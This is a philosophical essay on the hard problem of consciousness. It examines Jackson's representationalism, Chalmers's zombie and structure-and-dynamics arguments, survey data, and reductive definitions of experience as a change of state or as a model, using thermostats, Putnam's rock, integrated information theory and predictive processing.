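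Jackson's solution is representationalism, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it represents things as being. When people attend to their experience of a tomato, they notice only features that the tomato appears to have. Jackson infers that redness is not a property of the experience. The experience represents the tomato as red, much as a belief in fairies represents the world as containing them. We can explain that belief without adding fairies to physics. Similarly, if redness as it appears to us seems to have no place in the physical world, a materialist can say that nothing has it.

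Jackson also explains why redness seems non-physical. If colour vision evolved to help animals find food, it detects complicated patterns in light that distinguish edible things from the forest behind them. People normally must gather a great deal of information to discover such patterns, but colour vision detects them at a glance, just as we see at a glance that something is round. Colours therefore look like simple features of objects, and since no simple physical feature matches them, they seem non-physical.

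Jackson still has to explain the difference between seeing a red ball and merely believing that one is there. He lists five things that set perception apart. Perception represents many features at once, such as colour, shape and position, and it can't represent shape without also representing colour. It does this without first representing something else, such as words on a page. It represents things as acting on the perceiver, and it influences beliefs without being a belief. If a state meets these conditions, he says, "we get the phenomenology for free". When Mary leaves the room, she enters a state of this kind for the first time, and she gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine it. Jackson therefore comes to agree with Lewis and Nemirow, though he thinks nobody could have known they were right without representationalism.

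Closer To Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument* reports Torin Alter's objection that even if representation accounts for everything about what an experience is like, a materialist faces a new version of the Mary problem. It seems Mary could know all about the five conditions and still not know what it is like to represent something as red in this way. Jackson's explanation of why redness seems non-physical survives this objection, but his claim that any state meeting all five conditions is thereby felt fails the relocation test, because one can still ask why such a state is felt.

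Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, traces Jackson's change of mind to a different worry. If Mary's experience of red isn't physical, and physical events have only physical causes, then the experience can't be what makes her say "so that's what red is like". On this view, epiphenomenalism, experience has no physical effects, and Robinson says that Jackson came to think it incoherent. Robinson replies that we needn't accept that physical events have only physical causes. Chalmers's zombie argument makes this worry more serious.

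### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is a being physically identical to a person but without experience. It drops a hot pan, shouts and complains about its hand, but feels nothing. Brown, in *David Chalmers on Mind and Consciousness*, sets out Chalmers's argument using P for a complete physical description of the world and Q for some truth about experience, such as "someone feels pain":

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
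2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

"Conceivable" here means that an ideal reasoner would never find a contradiction in the description of a zombie world. Most materialists accept that materialism is false if such a world is possible, because they hold that the physical facts determine all the others. They disagree with Chalmers about whether zombies are conceivable, and about whether everything conceivable is possible.

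Type-A materialists say zombies are inconceivable. If explaining the functions explains everything about pain, then anything that does everything a person in pain does is in pain, and anyone who seems to imagine otherwise has not thought it through.

Type-B materialists say that zombies are conceivable but impossible. They can point out that it also seems conceivable that water is not H2O, though this is impossible. Chalmers answers that a person who imagines this is describing something that really is possible. On Twin Earth the clear liquid in the lakes is XYZ, and if our own world had turned out like that, "water is not H2O" would have been true. He asks us to think of the zombie world as another way our world might have turned out, with everything physical in place but nobody feeling anything. Type-B materialists have to say that no possible world fits this description, although it contains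 no contradiction. Chalmers finds such an impossibility strange, because nothing like it is needed for water or gold. Type-B materialists can reply that experience may be an exception because we think about it in an unusual way.

### A zombie would say the same

A zombie would insist that it was conscious, and even write articles about the hard problem, because its brain would produce the same words as the brain of the person it duplicates. In *There Is No ‘Hard Problem Of Consciousness’* (2026), the physicist Carlo Rovelli argues that this makes the zombie argument "self-defeating". He says that when he introspects, physical processes in his brain convince him that he has experience. The same processes would convince his zombie twin, who would be wrong. He asks why, if zombies are possible, he should trust his own conviction that he has a non-physical experience.

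The objection is especially awkward for Chalmers, who doesn't dispute in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that behaviour has a physical explanation or that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that physical events have only physical causes. His statement that he is conscious must therefore have a complete explanation that doesn't mention experience. He calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment and gives it a chapter.

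He answers that people know about their experience directly, by having it, and not by noticing how convinced they are of it. The experience itself is their evidence. A zombie's brain produces the same statements without that evidence, so the zombie's mistake gives us no reason to doubt ourselves. Similarly, a person who sees a tomato on the table needn't doubt it because somebody else is hallucinating one.

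In the analogy, the person who sees the tomato says so because it is there, and would say something different if it weren't. But on Chalmers's view, if our experiences vanished we would go on saying all the same things, including that we know about our experiences directly. He has to accept that people describe their experiences correctly although the experiences don't cause the descriptions. This is hard to believe but not contradictory, so "self-defeating" is too strong. The argument would defeat itself only if conviction were our sole evidence of experience, which Chalmers denies. Someone who shares Robinson's doubts about causal closure can avoid this consequence by holding that experiences do cause what we say about them, but should then expect physics to fail somewhere in the brain.

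Even if Rovelli's objection fails, zombies could still be inconceivable, and a type-A materialist can use his point to argue that they are. If something is convinced that it is in pain, attends to the pain, dreads it and can't think of anything else, it is hard to say what it lacks. People who think the zombie lacks the pain itself won't be persuaded.

### Structure and dynamics

The arguments so far leave open the possibility that we don't know enough physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Stoljar suggests that Mary might be able to deduce what red is like from physical facts that nobody has discovered yet. Since we don't know those facts, we can't say what she could deduce from them. Tom McClelland turned this into a dilemma for defenders of the Mary argument. If they can't explain why a completed science would still leave out experience, we shouldn't accept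 the argument. If they can, their explanation already counts against materialism, and the Mary argument is unnecessary.

Chalmers has tried to give such a reason. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, he argues from what any physical account would have to be like:

1. Physical truths concern only structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how they change and affect one another.
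2. From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not just truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody can deduce truths about experience from physical truths.

The conclusion is about our understanding. To draw a conclusion about the world, Chalmers must also claim that whatever we can't deduce from the physical truths isn't physical. Type-B materialists reject that claim, as they reject the corresponding step in the zombie argument.

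Boiling illustrates how a successful deduction works. Forces hold the molecules of liquid water together. Heating makes the molecules move faster, until some are fast enough to escape. Jackson notes that someone who knows this knows about boiling, because boiling consists of changes in how the molecules move and where they are. A detailed account of the brain would also describe arrangements and changes, such as which neurons fire and how this affects other neurons. A person could deduce from it how someone tells red from green and what they say about the two colors, but it seems nothing in it would imply that red looks to them the way it does.

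This reasoning is meant to cover future discoveries too, so it applies to those Chalmers calls type-C materialists, who think that the gap will close in time. Nagel compared our position with that of a pre-Socratic philosopher told that matter is energy, who would lack the concepts to understand how this could be true. According to Brown, Chalmers replies that future science will either find more structure and function, and we can ask again why it is felt, or go beyond structure and function, which he regards as giving up materialism.

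Some critics deny that physical truths are limited to structure and dynamics. Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, accepts that the argument is valid but rejects this premise, appealing to the large, familiar objects of daily life rather than those of physics. This would help materialists only if the extra truths about brains also implied truths about experience. Others follow Bertrand Russell's suggestion that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself, and add that matter's inner nature may account for experience. They avoid a separate realm of mind, but they accept Chalmers's point that structure and dynamics aren't enough to explain experience.

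In *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, Roelofs describes a more technical problem found by Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers. Chalmers counts truths about space and time as structural, but he also defines words for space and time by their role in causing experiences of space and time. Some structural truths then involve experience by definition, which makes it easy to deduce something about experience from structure. Roelofs argues that a small change to the premise solves this and isn't ad hoc.

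Type-A materialists reply most directly, saying that truths about experience are very complicated truths about structure and dynamics. Much of what we can say about red does concern structure, including that it resembles orange more than blue and that it stands out against green. Chalmers thinks that something is left over when we have listed all these relations, but his argument can't persuade type-A materialists because it assumes this, and they deny it.

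### Does every argument beg the question?

Glenn Carruthers and Elizabeth Schier use "Hard Phenomenon" for consciousness understood as something that structure and function can't explain. They argued in 2017 that every argument for its existence begs the question. They think the debate continues because most materialists are drawn to at least one of the intuitions that support dualism and try to accommodate it when they should deny it. They conclude that we have no reason to believe there is a hard problem.

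The charge of begging the question clearly fits the argument from structure and dynamics, which includes the disputed claim as a premise. It also fits Levine's argument, though less obviously. Everyone agrees that pain has a feeling in the ordinary sense, but Levine's argument requires the feeling to be something more than what pain does, and a type-A materialist would say the feeling is a further set of functions. Chalmers's zombie argument requires that zombies be conceivable, and he defends this largely by pointing out that no contradiction appears in the idea. *Zombie Intuitions* describes intuitions about what is conceivable as the ultimate foundation of the hard problem.

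The Mary case is a better test, because many materialists accept more of the story. Lewis, Nemirow and the later Jackson agree that she gains something when she leaves the room. Materialists who say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way go further and agree that she gains knowledge, so they accept everything needed to conclude that our understanding has a gap. Only those who agree with Dennett that she learns nothing can object that this weaker argument begs the question.

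Carruthers and Schier would answer that these materialists accept the gap because the intuition has misled them. They may be right, but that wouldn't show that the argument begs the question. An argument doesn't beg the question merely because its premise is an intuition, provided the people it addresses find the premise plausible on reflection. Chalmers concedes that he can't prove there is a further problem, and adds that "all arguments involve intuition somewhere".

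We can also have reason to believe something without a neutral argument for it. Nobody has an argument for the external world that would satisfy a determined sceptic, and few people think they should therefore doubt that it exists. The comparison isn't perfect, since almost nobody sincerely doubts the external world and many philosophers do doubt the hard problem. But type-A materialists also have no neutral argument for their claim that only functions need explaining. Carruthers and Schier describe the debate as a stalemate, and they are right that none of the four arguments should move a convinced type-A materialist. To get further, one side would have to show that the intuition is or isn't trustworthy, perhaps by explaining why people have it.

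### How opinion divides

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers around the world who publish in English about many topics, including consciousness. Of the 7,685 it invited, 1,785 completed it. These are the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer, leaving out "other":

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8% |
| Are zombies possible? | Conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4% |
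| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1% |

Physicalism is another name for materialism. About 1,000 people answered the question on the hard problem. Many had volunteered to answer extra questions, so they may not be typical. Still, the first and third rows add up to more than 100%, so a fair number of philosophers probably accept both the hard problem and materialism. The answers on zombies fit this. The most popular was the type-B view, which accepts a gap in our understanding but not in the world, and it had more than twice the support of the type-A view. In 1996 Chalmers reported that informal surveys ran "two or three to one" in favour of a further problem, and the 2020 result was close to two to one. Those who had also taken part in 2009 had moved slightly towards thinking that zombies are possible.

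People outside philosophy seem to share the intuition about Mary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 82% of respondents in a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) said that she would not know what it is like to see red while she was in the room, and the result held across a range of demographic groups. Type-B materialists say the same, so the result isn't evidence that most people are dualists.

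A newer survey, *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), asked participants more directly whether consciousness has a physical basis and whether it interacts with the physical world, then asked the same questions about digestion. They generally thought digestion was physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. The comparison makes it unlikely that they misunderstood the questions or doubted physical explanations of the body in general.

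## Experience defined as a change of state

On the simplest reductive definition, to experience something is just to be changed by it. Light from a tomato changes cells in the retina, those cells change others deeper in the brain, and the person ends up in a different state than they would have otherwise. Those changes are the experience of the tomato. If that is all "experience" means, nobody has to explain why experience accompanies them, just as nobody has to explain why DNA that does a gene's job is a gene.

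Everyday experience gives the definition some support. People stop noticing a constant smell after a few minutes, and they often notice the hum of a fan only when it stops. The definition also requires nothing beyond physics, and anyone can check whether a thing has changed.

### From change to energy and feedback

Few philosophers defend this bare version, but people in online discussions sometimes come close. One reader, commenting on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, described thought as a change of inner state in which energy carries information. The reader proposed a dictionary definition of consciousness as a state of matter with a memory and an inner release of energy, and gave as examples a fire, a star, a smartphone, a virus and a single neuron. These examples are at least consistent with the definition. Others borrow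 from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and require a loop. They propose that some neurons receive their own output as part of their input, and that other neurons interpret this stream of self-sensing as experience.

Pepperell (2018), in *Consciousness as a Physical Process Caused by the Organization of Energy*, develops a related idea much further. He describes the kinetic energy of a moving object as a difference of motion, and the potential energy of a stretched rope as a difference of tension. He calls such a difference an "actualized difference" when it is at work in nature and isn't just a term in an equation. He holds that there is something it is like, from the inside, to undergo one, so being a rope under great tension feels different from being the same rope when it is slack.

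Pepperell thinks consciousness also requires energy to be organised in a certain way, so he doesn't conclude that ropes are conscious. He has evidence that the organisation matters more than the amount. The brain uses about 85% as much energy in non-REM sleep as in waking, yet some people remain minimally conscious on only 42% of the healthy level. Measures of organisation are better indicators of consciousness. In one method, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record the electrical response, and see how far an algorithm can compress the recording. Responses that spread widely and in complicated ways compress poorly, and the resulting score tracks how conscious a patient is. Anaesthetics also disrupt the feedback through which distant regions of the brain affect one another. Pepperell compares the conscious brain to a video camera pointed at a screen that shows the camera's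 own output, a loop that produces elaborate patterns. He thinks there is something it is like to be the video system, though it isn't conscious, and that consciousness comes from the far more complex loops in a brain.

This is a reasonable hypothesis about which brains are conscious, but it doesn't reduce experience to energy. Pepperell's rope already has experience, however faint, in Nagel's sense of "something it is like", and the loops only turn that experience into what Pepperell calls consciousness. He infers the rope's inner side from observing nature, although he also holds that no outside observer has access to it. It is hard to see what supports this inference, since a creaking rope is evidence of tension but not of what tension is like for the rope. Closer To Truth's *Pepperell's Organization of Energy* raises the separate challenge of explaining why energy goes with consciousness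 in the brain but not in the liver or heart. Pepperell can answer that the liver lacks the right loops, but that explains the difference by the loops rather than by energy.

### A thermostat's night

Suppose a bedroom thermostat has three states. Below 17°C it is "too cold" and runs a heater. Above 23°C it is "too hot" and runs a cooler. Between those temperatures it is "right" and does nothing. At 10 p.m. the room is at 20°C, and by 8 a.m. the thermostat has changed state six times.

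| Time | Change of state | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11.30 p.m. | right → too cold | Somebody opens a window |
| 12.15 a.m. | too cold → right | The heater warms the room |
| 3.00 a.m. | right → too cold | The night gets colder |
| 3.40 a.m. | too cold → right | The heater warms the room |
| 6.30 a.m. | right → too hot | The sun reaches the sensor |
| 7.00 a.m. | too hot → right | The cooler cools the room |

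If experience is a change of state, the thermostat has six experiences of four kinds, because two of the changes happen twice. It spends 85 minutes in the state "too cold", but it experiences something only when it enters and leaves that state. This is odd even to someone willing to believe that thermostats have experiences, because one would expect an experience of cold to last as long as the cold.

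A defender could count smaller changes, but these would not distinguish the thermostat from the bedroom wall. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends slightly whenever the temperature shifts, and the wall also expands and contracts all night. The thermostat's three states stand out only because they determine what the heater and cooler do, so identifying them requires looking at what a change does as well as whether it happens.

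Under this definition, an ice cube on a kitchen table experiences the warmth of the room until it has melted. Because it changes continuously, its experience is steadier than a thermostat's experience of the temperature in a bedroom. Yet nothing in the cube uses the change for anything. Someone who already considers fires and stars conscious may accept that the cube has experiences, but most people would take this as a sign that the definition doesn't capture what they mean by experience.

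A steady pain raises the opposite problem. If experience is a change of state, a toothache that stays exactly the same for an hour should disappear once the person has settled into it, but it doesn't. A defender of the definition will point out that the person's neurons keep firing throughout. But neurons also keep firing in dreamless sleep, so change in the brain can't by itself be what separates an hour of toothache from an hour without one. The defender has to say which changes make up the ache, and defining experience as a change of state doesn't identify them.

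It might still be true that nothing can have an experience without changing. The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues for this in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, using the television series *Bewitched*, in which Samantha twitches her nose and everybody else freezes until she twitches it again. They don't notice that anything has happened, and Brette finds it clear that they experienced nothing while frozen. This is weak evidence, because frozen people couldn't have formed a memory of an experience even if they had one. Even if he is right, experience would only require change, as fire requires oxygen, and a requirement is not a definition. Brette denies that the thermostat is conscious. He adds that it doesn't even perceive temperature, since someone could replace its sensor with a random number generator and the rest of the device would work the same way. Only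 an outside observer can connect its states with the temperature of the room.

### Chalmers's thermostat

Chalmers has taken the idea of a conscious thermostat more seriously than most philosophers, but he does not defend the definition. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, he replied to Lloyd's proposal of a small artificial neural network as a model of consciousness. Chalmers argued that if a network of five units sheds light on consciousness, a single unit should too, so one might as well ask what it is like to be a thermostat.

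He was partly serious. He found most of the functions that people propose as requirements for experience too demanding. Dogs and cats presumably have experiences although they can't report them, and a dog might well see things without being able to think about its own seeing. Requiring complexity doesn't help either unless someone specifies what the complexity is for. Life requires complexity, but only because adaptation and reproduction do. The most essential feature of colour vision seems to be that a system tells certain things apart and uses the result to control its behaviour, which a thermostat also does.

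Chalmers, however, suggests that a basic law of nature connects information with experience, rather than defining experience as the switching of states. If a system has a set of states with different effects, the law would imply, at least in some cases, experiences with the same structure of differences. If the law covered thermostats, this one would have three very simple kinds of experience, one for each state. Each would last as long as its state, so the toothache would not be a problem for this view.

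Chalmers's law would add something to physics. Someone who knew every physical fact about the thermostat could deny that it had experiences without contradicting themselves, though they would be mistaken if the law were true. If experience is defined as a change of state, the same denial is a contradiction, like saying that a bachelor is married. Chalmers needs evidence for his law and admits that he has only indirect support, whereas the definition seems to need no evidence, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

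The commentary also explains why the definition fails the relocation test. We can explain everything a thermostat does, including why it switches at 17°C, without explaining why switching should feel like anything. Chalmers thinks such simple models are useful because they make this obvious. A larger network would do more, and a theorist could explain more of what it does, but the gap between the process and the experience would be "as wide as ever". This is the argument from structure and dynamics applied to a very small system. A defender of the definition can answer that the question is confused, since any change that happens is by definition experienced. But a child who watches an ice cube melt and wonders whether it feels the warmth doesn't seem to be misusing a word, and the only reason to call the child confused is the definition itself.

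### "As felt by the system"

In its bare form, the definition passes the circularity test, because one can explain change without mentioning experience. But a defender faced with the ice cube is likely to say that experience is a change as felt by the system, or a change from the system's own point of view. This excludes the cube, if the cube feels nothing. It also makes the definition circular, because "felt" is the word that the definition was meant to replace. Pepperell's phrase "something it is like, intrinsically" has the same problem. So does the claim that some neurons interpret a loop as experience, unless someone can explain what it means to interpret a thing as experience.

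In *The Semantics of 'What it's like' and the Nature of Consciousness*, Daniel Stoljar (2016) argued that sentences containing Nagel's phrase "what it is like" describe relations in which events affect individuals. If the phrase's meaning comes down to being affected, the state-change definition might seem nearly right.

D'Ambrosio and Stoljar, in *Two Notions of Resemblance and the Semantics of 'What it's Like'*, set out the analysis and the reasons for it. When Bill goes bungee jumping and Mary gets anxious, one can ask what it is like for Bill to jump, but also what it is like for Mary when Bill jumps. So the phrase has room for two people, the one who does something and the one whom it affects. People also use the phrase where nobody's feelings are in question, as when they ask what it will be like for the UK to leave the EU. The proposal that fits both facts is that

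y's toothache is like something to x if and only if it affects x in some way W.

Usually x and y are the same person. The context determines which ways of being affected count.

On this analysis, the state-change definition is either too broad or circular, depending on what "affects" means. In the broad sense, the sun affects an ice cube, but there is something it is like for the cube to lie in the sun only in the sense in which there is something it is like for the UK to leave the EU, which isn't experience. If "affects" means "affects how x feels", the definition excludes the cube but is circular again. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Joseph Gottlieb's "Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness"* calls this second reading the Affective View, on which "there is something it is like for Michael to perceive a tree" means that there is some way Michael feels as a result of perceiving it.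 D'Ambrosio and Stoljar write that the relation of affecting is "characteristically experiential but not necessarily so", so we can't use the general notion to determine when an experience is present.

None of this counts against Stoljar, who wasn't offering a reduction. He wanted to show what Nagel's phrase means and to defend Nagel's definition of a conscious state against the charge that it is empty. His analysis also helps distinguish being affected from being changed, since a steady toothache can affect someone in the same way for an hour. It requires an event to affect somebody, whereas the state-change definition mentions only a thing that changes, not a subject.

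Klein and Barron (2025), in *Studying the whole of consciousness*, begin from Stoljar's relation and ask which creatures can stand in it. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and becomes more sensitive to food when it is hungry, so events affect it. Klein and Barron deny that it is conscious, because it can decide what to do by acting on its strongest drive. A bird that is cold, hungry and in danger has to weigh needs that call for incompatible actions against risks and opportunities. They think that sensations become conscious when an animal brings them together in a common framework for doing this. By this standard insects are probably conscious, and nematodes, plants and rocks are not. This may well be the right place to draw the line, but it is drawn by the weighing of needs, since worms and birds both undergo changes.

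### The rock and the pail

Another way to narrow the definition is to look at the pattern of changes and ignore what, if anything, the system feels. A brain passes through a highly structured sequence of states. Some functionalists compare this to a computer running a program, which is roughly a set of states with rules for moving from one to the next. They hold that anything running the right program has the corresponding experience, whatever it is made of. An ice cube doesn't seem to run any program of interest, but there are two arguments that it might, along with everything else.

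The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water standing in the sun. Warm water rises and cool water sinks, bacteria breed, and the molecules move in very complicated ways. For a short period, these events might by chance match the steps of a human being's program one by one. If running the program is enough to have that person's thoughts and feelings, the water would briefly have them.

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that no luck is needed. His argument covers any program, but the thermostat's night is short enough to illustrate it:

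1. Between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. the thermostat is in the states right, too cold, right, too cold, right, too hot, right.
2. A rock in the garden is never in exactly the same physical state twice during those hours, because its surroundings keep affecting it in tiny ways.
3. Divide the rock's night at the six times when the thermostat switched. Use "too cold" as a label for all the physical states that the rock was in during the second and fourth periods, "too hot" for those in the sixth, and "right" for the rest.
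4. Under these labels the rock goes through the thermostat's states in the right order, and each state of the rock causes the next.

The same mapping works for a program as long as the one a brain runs, so if passing through the right sequence of states is sufficient for experience, every rock has every experience anyone could have.

The usual reply, which Chalmers has developed, is that the rock matches only what the thermostat did, not what it would have done. If nobody had opened the window, the thermostat would have stayed in the state "right" at 11.30 p.m., but the rock's labels weren't chosen to match that. A system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs. Chalmers adds that the parts of the program's states must correspond to separate parts of the object. Otherwise a rock with a clock and a dial attached would still count as running any program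 that takes no input.

This reply deals with the rock and the pail, but in 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that it has a strange consequence. Suppose a machine has some experience because it runs a certain program on a certain input. Maudlin's machine stores its symbols in a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Since the program and input are fixed, an engineer can work out every step beforehand and build a second machine, which Maudlin called Olympia, with an arm that passes along the troughs and fills or empties them in the order worked out. Olympia goes through the same steps with hardly any activity. But it would do the wrong thing with any other input, so according to the reply it isn't running the program.

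The engineer can fix this by placing a complete copy of the first machine beside each trough, with a trigger that starts the copy if the trough isn't in the expected state. The apparatus would now respond correctly to any input. On the actual input, no trigger goes off and the copies stay idle. The apparatus is running the program, so it should have the experience. Then someone jams the triggers. The run goes exactly as before, but the apparatus would no longer respond correctly to other inputs, so it should have no experience.

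If experience depended partly on changes that would have happened in other circumstances, whether a system feels anything would depend on machinery that never moves. Maudlin thought that a system's experience during a period must depend on its physical activity in that period, and concluded that this is incompatible with the view that running the right program is enough for experience. Some functionalists give up the claim about activity, since a system's causal organisation includes what it would do in other circumstances. But someone who defines experience as a change of state can't give up that claim and keep the definition. If only the changes that happen are relevant, Putnam's rock counts as having experiences, and if the changes that would have happened are relevant too, an experience is no longer something that a system undergoes.

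### Integrated information

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a system is conscious only if its parts affect one another so thoroughly that it can't be divided without losing something. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, hold that consciousness is a fundamental property that comes in degrees and is common among living things, and that even some very simple systems may have a little. On their view, heaps of sand, groups of people, and networks in which signals travel only forwards have none, and digital computers would experience next to nothing, even if they simulated a human brain faithfully. The theory therefore isn't a kind of functionalism, and Putnam's labels make no difference to it, since they don't change how the parts of a rock affect one another.

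The theory measures integration with a quantity called phi (Φ), and there are several versions. Aaronson explains an early one in four steps:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Hold B at its actual state, set A at random, and measure how unpredictable B's next state becomes, in bits. The result is the effective information from A to B, written EI(A→B). Then do the same in the other direction.
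3. Add the two: Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).
4. Try every division and find the weakest, after correcting for the fact that lopsided divisions score low automatically. Φ for the whole system is the value at that division.

If two on-off switches each copy the other at every step, setting either at random makes the other's next state completely unpredictable, which is one bit each way, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch keeps its own state instead, Φ is 0, because neither affects the other. Tononi accepted that in early versions of the theory a thermostat has a small amount of consciousness. A reader told Brette that the 2014 version would give a thermostat none, because its signals travel only forwards. Brette answered that the heater warms the room and the room then affects the thermostat, so it isn't strictly a one-way system.

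Aaronson objected that a high Φ is very easy to get. He described a system that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, a grid of numbers chosen so that every group of outputs depends as much as possible on every group of inputs. The error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs rely on the same mathematics. With a slightly modified matrix, Φ is half the information the system holds. If the list had about a hundred trillion entries, which existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain, and longer lists would raise it without limit. Aaronson also argued that a network in which each logic gate connects to only a few others can have nearly as high a Φ.

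According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi agreed that such a network is conscious and added that a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a trillion gates would have a Φ of about a million, and a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any brain. A single line of gates has a Φ close to zero, however long it is.

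Tononi defended the conscious grid partly by warning against common sense, which once led people to think that the sun went round the earth. Aaronson answered that scientists can correct intuitions about a thing only once they agree on what they are talking about. If somebody invented a thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice, nobody would call it a discovery about heat, because heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Similarly, "conscious" gets its meaning from clear cases, such as people who are awake, who are conscious, and rocks and walls, which aren't. A theory might teach us something about difficult cases, such as fish and people in comas. This argument gives a reason for the scope test, and it seems decisive against Φ as a definition of "experience". It is weaker against Φ as a hypothesis about nature, since scientists have sometimes found that a clear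 case didn't belong, as when they learned that whales aren't fish.

The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on evidence, and Tononi offered the example of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. It has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, but removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness, whereas removing the cortex eliminates it. The theory can explain this, because the modules of the cerebellum have few connections with one another. Aaronson found the argument ironic. If scientists may not assume that a grid is unconscious, they may not assume that the cerebellum is either, since it might have a rich experience of its own that nobody hears about. Tononi has a partial answer. Patients who lose the cerebellum can still describe their experience, which is good evidence that it contributes little to what they describe. But this supports the theory only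 as an account of which parts of the brain contribute to the experience a person reports, so it doesn't extend to a grid, which makes no reports.

Tononi also appealed to what it is like to look at a blank screen. A person is aware of many locations at once, each left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. He argued that something physical must have causal relations with the same structure, and that a grid has them. Aaronson first mocked this by remarking that a wall needn't feel anything just because seeing it feels like something. In a later post, *Integrated Information Theory*, he agreed that Tononi would never reason so crudely. His better objection is that looking at a rope is also a structured experience, with points to the left, to the right and in between, yet a line of gates scores almost nothing. At most, Tononi's argument gives a reason to expect grid-like connections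 in the parts of the brain that deal with space, but it doesn't show that those connections would be conscious on their own.

Tononi says he derives Φ from five postulates about what a conscious system must be like, including that it is unified and has causal power over itself. Aaronson couldn't find the derivation, and asked why the formula had gone through several versions if the postulates determined it. The theory therefore gives a reason for requiring integration, but not yet a convincing one for measuring it with Φ.

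Aaronson doesn't treat integrated information theory as an answer to the hard problem, because he says he can imagine beings with a Φ a trillion times higher than ours who feel nothing. He takes it to address what he calls the "Pretty-Hard Problem" of which physical systems are conscious. This is a fair reading, because Tononi starts from features of experience and asks what a physical system must be like to support them. He is entitled to use the idea of experience for that purpose, unlike someone who wants to define experience away.

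### What happened to change

Tononi replied to Aaronson that the causal relations that matter in the grid "obtain whether the elements are on or off". The theory therefore seems to allow a grid to be conscious while none of its gates is switching, provided that they could switch. So in the most rigorous version of the repair, a system doesn't have to change to have an experience. Maudlin would presumably find this as strange as his idle copies.

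A system can also change without meeting the condition. A video feedback system changes far more visibly than a person lying still with a toothache, but Pepperell thinks only the person is conscious, because of how the brain's loops are organised. A nematode changes whenever it meets food, but Klein and Barron think it feels nothing because it has no need to weigh one demand against another. If consciousness tracks the condition in cases like these, the condition provides the explanation, and "experience is a change of state" only describes something that conscious systems usually also do.

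A defender could drop the slogan and define experience by the condition instead. That would be an improvement, but the relocation test would apply again, because asking why a looped or highly integrated system feels anything makes as much sense as asking the same about the thermostat. The conditions tried here also omit building a model of the signals a system receives, which Brette thinks brains may do and thermostats don't.

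## Experience defined as a model

A brain, unlike a thermostat, may build a model of whatever causes its signals and correct the model when it goes wrong. Several reductionists think that experience is a model of this kind, or the content of one. This definition explains a steady toothache better than defining experience as a change of state does, since a brain can go on representing damage to a tooth for an hour. It also allows for mistaken experiences, such as seeing a straight stick as bent because it stands in water.

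### Predict, compare, correct

In *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, the philosopher Evan Thompson borrows an example from Alva Noë. Somebody wakes during a power cut and crosses a dark bedroom to find a torch. They stub a toe on the furniture, realise that their mental map of the room is slightly wrong, and correct it. According to predictive processing, all perception works this way, though people rarely notice. The brain predicts the signals it will receive, compares them with the signals that arrive, and adjusts its model to reduce the difference, or prediction error. It can also reduce the error by moving the body, for example by putting out a hand to find the wall. According to Asterisk's *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, the advantage is that a brain that predicts well only has to deal with its errors, not all its input.

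Suppose the map puts a chair 200 cm from the bed, with a typical error of 20 cm. The person hits the chair after what feels like 150 cm, but people judge distance badly when they walk in the dark, so this signal has a typical error of 40 cm. The best estimate takes both into account and gives more weight to the more reliable one. The weight of the signal is

20² / (20² + 40²) = 0.2

so the estimate moves a fifth of the way from the prediction to the signal:

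200 + 0.2 × (150 − 200) = 190 cm

If the person had glimpsed the chair by moonlight, with a typical error of only 10 cm, the weight would be 0.8 and the new estimate 160 cm. In the theory, a brain makes corrections like this at many levels at once. The lowest levels predict simple features of the input from moment to moment, and higher levels predict objects, other people and, higher still, the person whose brain it is.

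None of the terms in this arithmetic refers to experience, and satellite navigation receivers use much the same method to track a car. Predictive processing is therefore a theory about the easy problems until someone adds a claim about which models, or which features of them, are experiences.

### A model that its user can't recognise

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger adds that the system must be unable to tell that its model is a model. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) describes the simplest form of consciousness as the presence of a world and sets three conditions for it. The system has a single model of the world whose contents are available for attention, action and other uses. The model represents those contents as happening now. The model is also "transparent", which means that introspection can't reach the earlier stages of processing that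 produced it. Someone who looks at a tomato seems to see the tomato itself, not a model of one. A system that met only these conditions would have what Metzinger calls "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness", a frozen world with no point of view.

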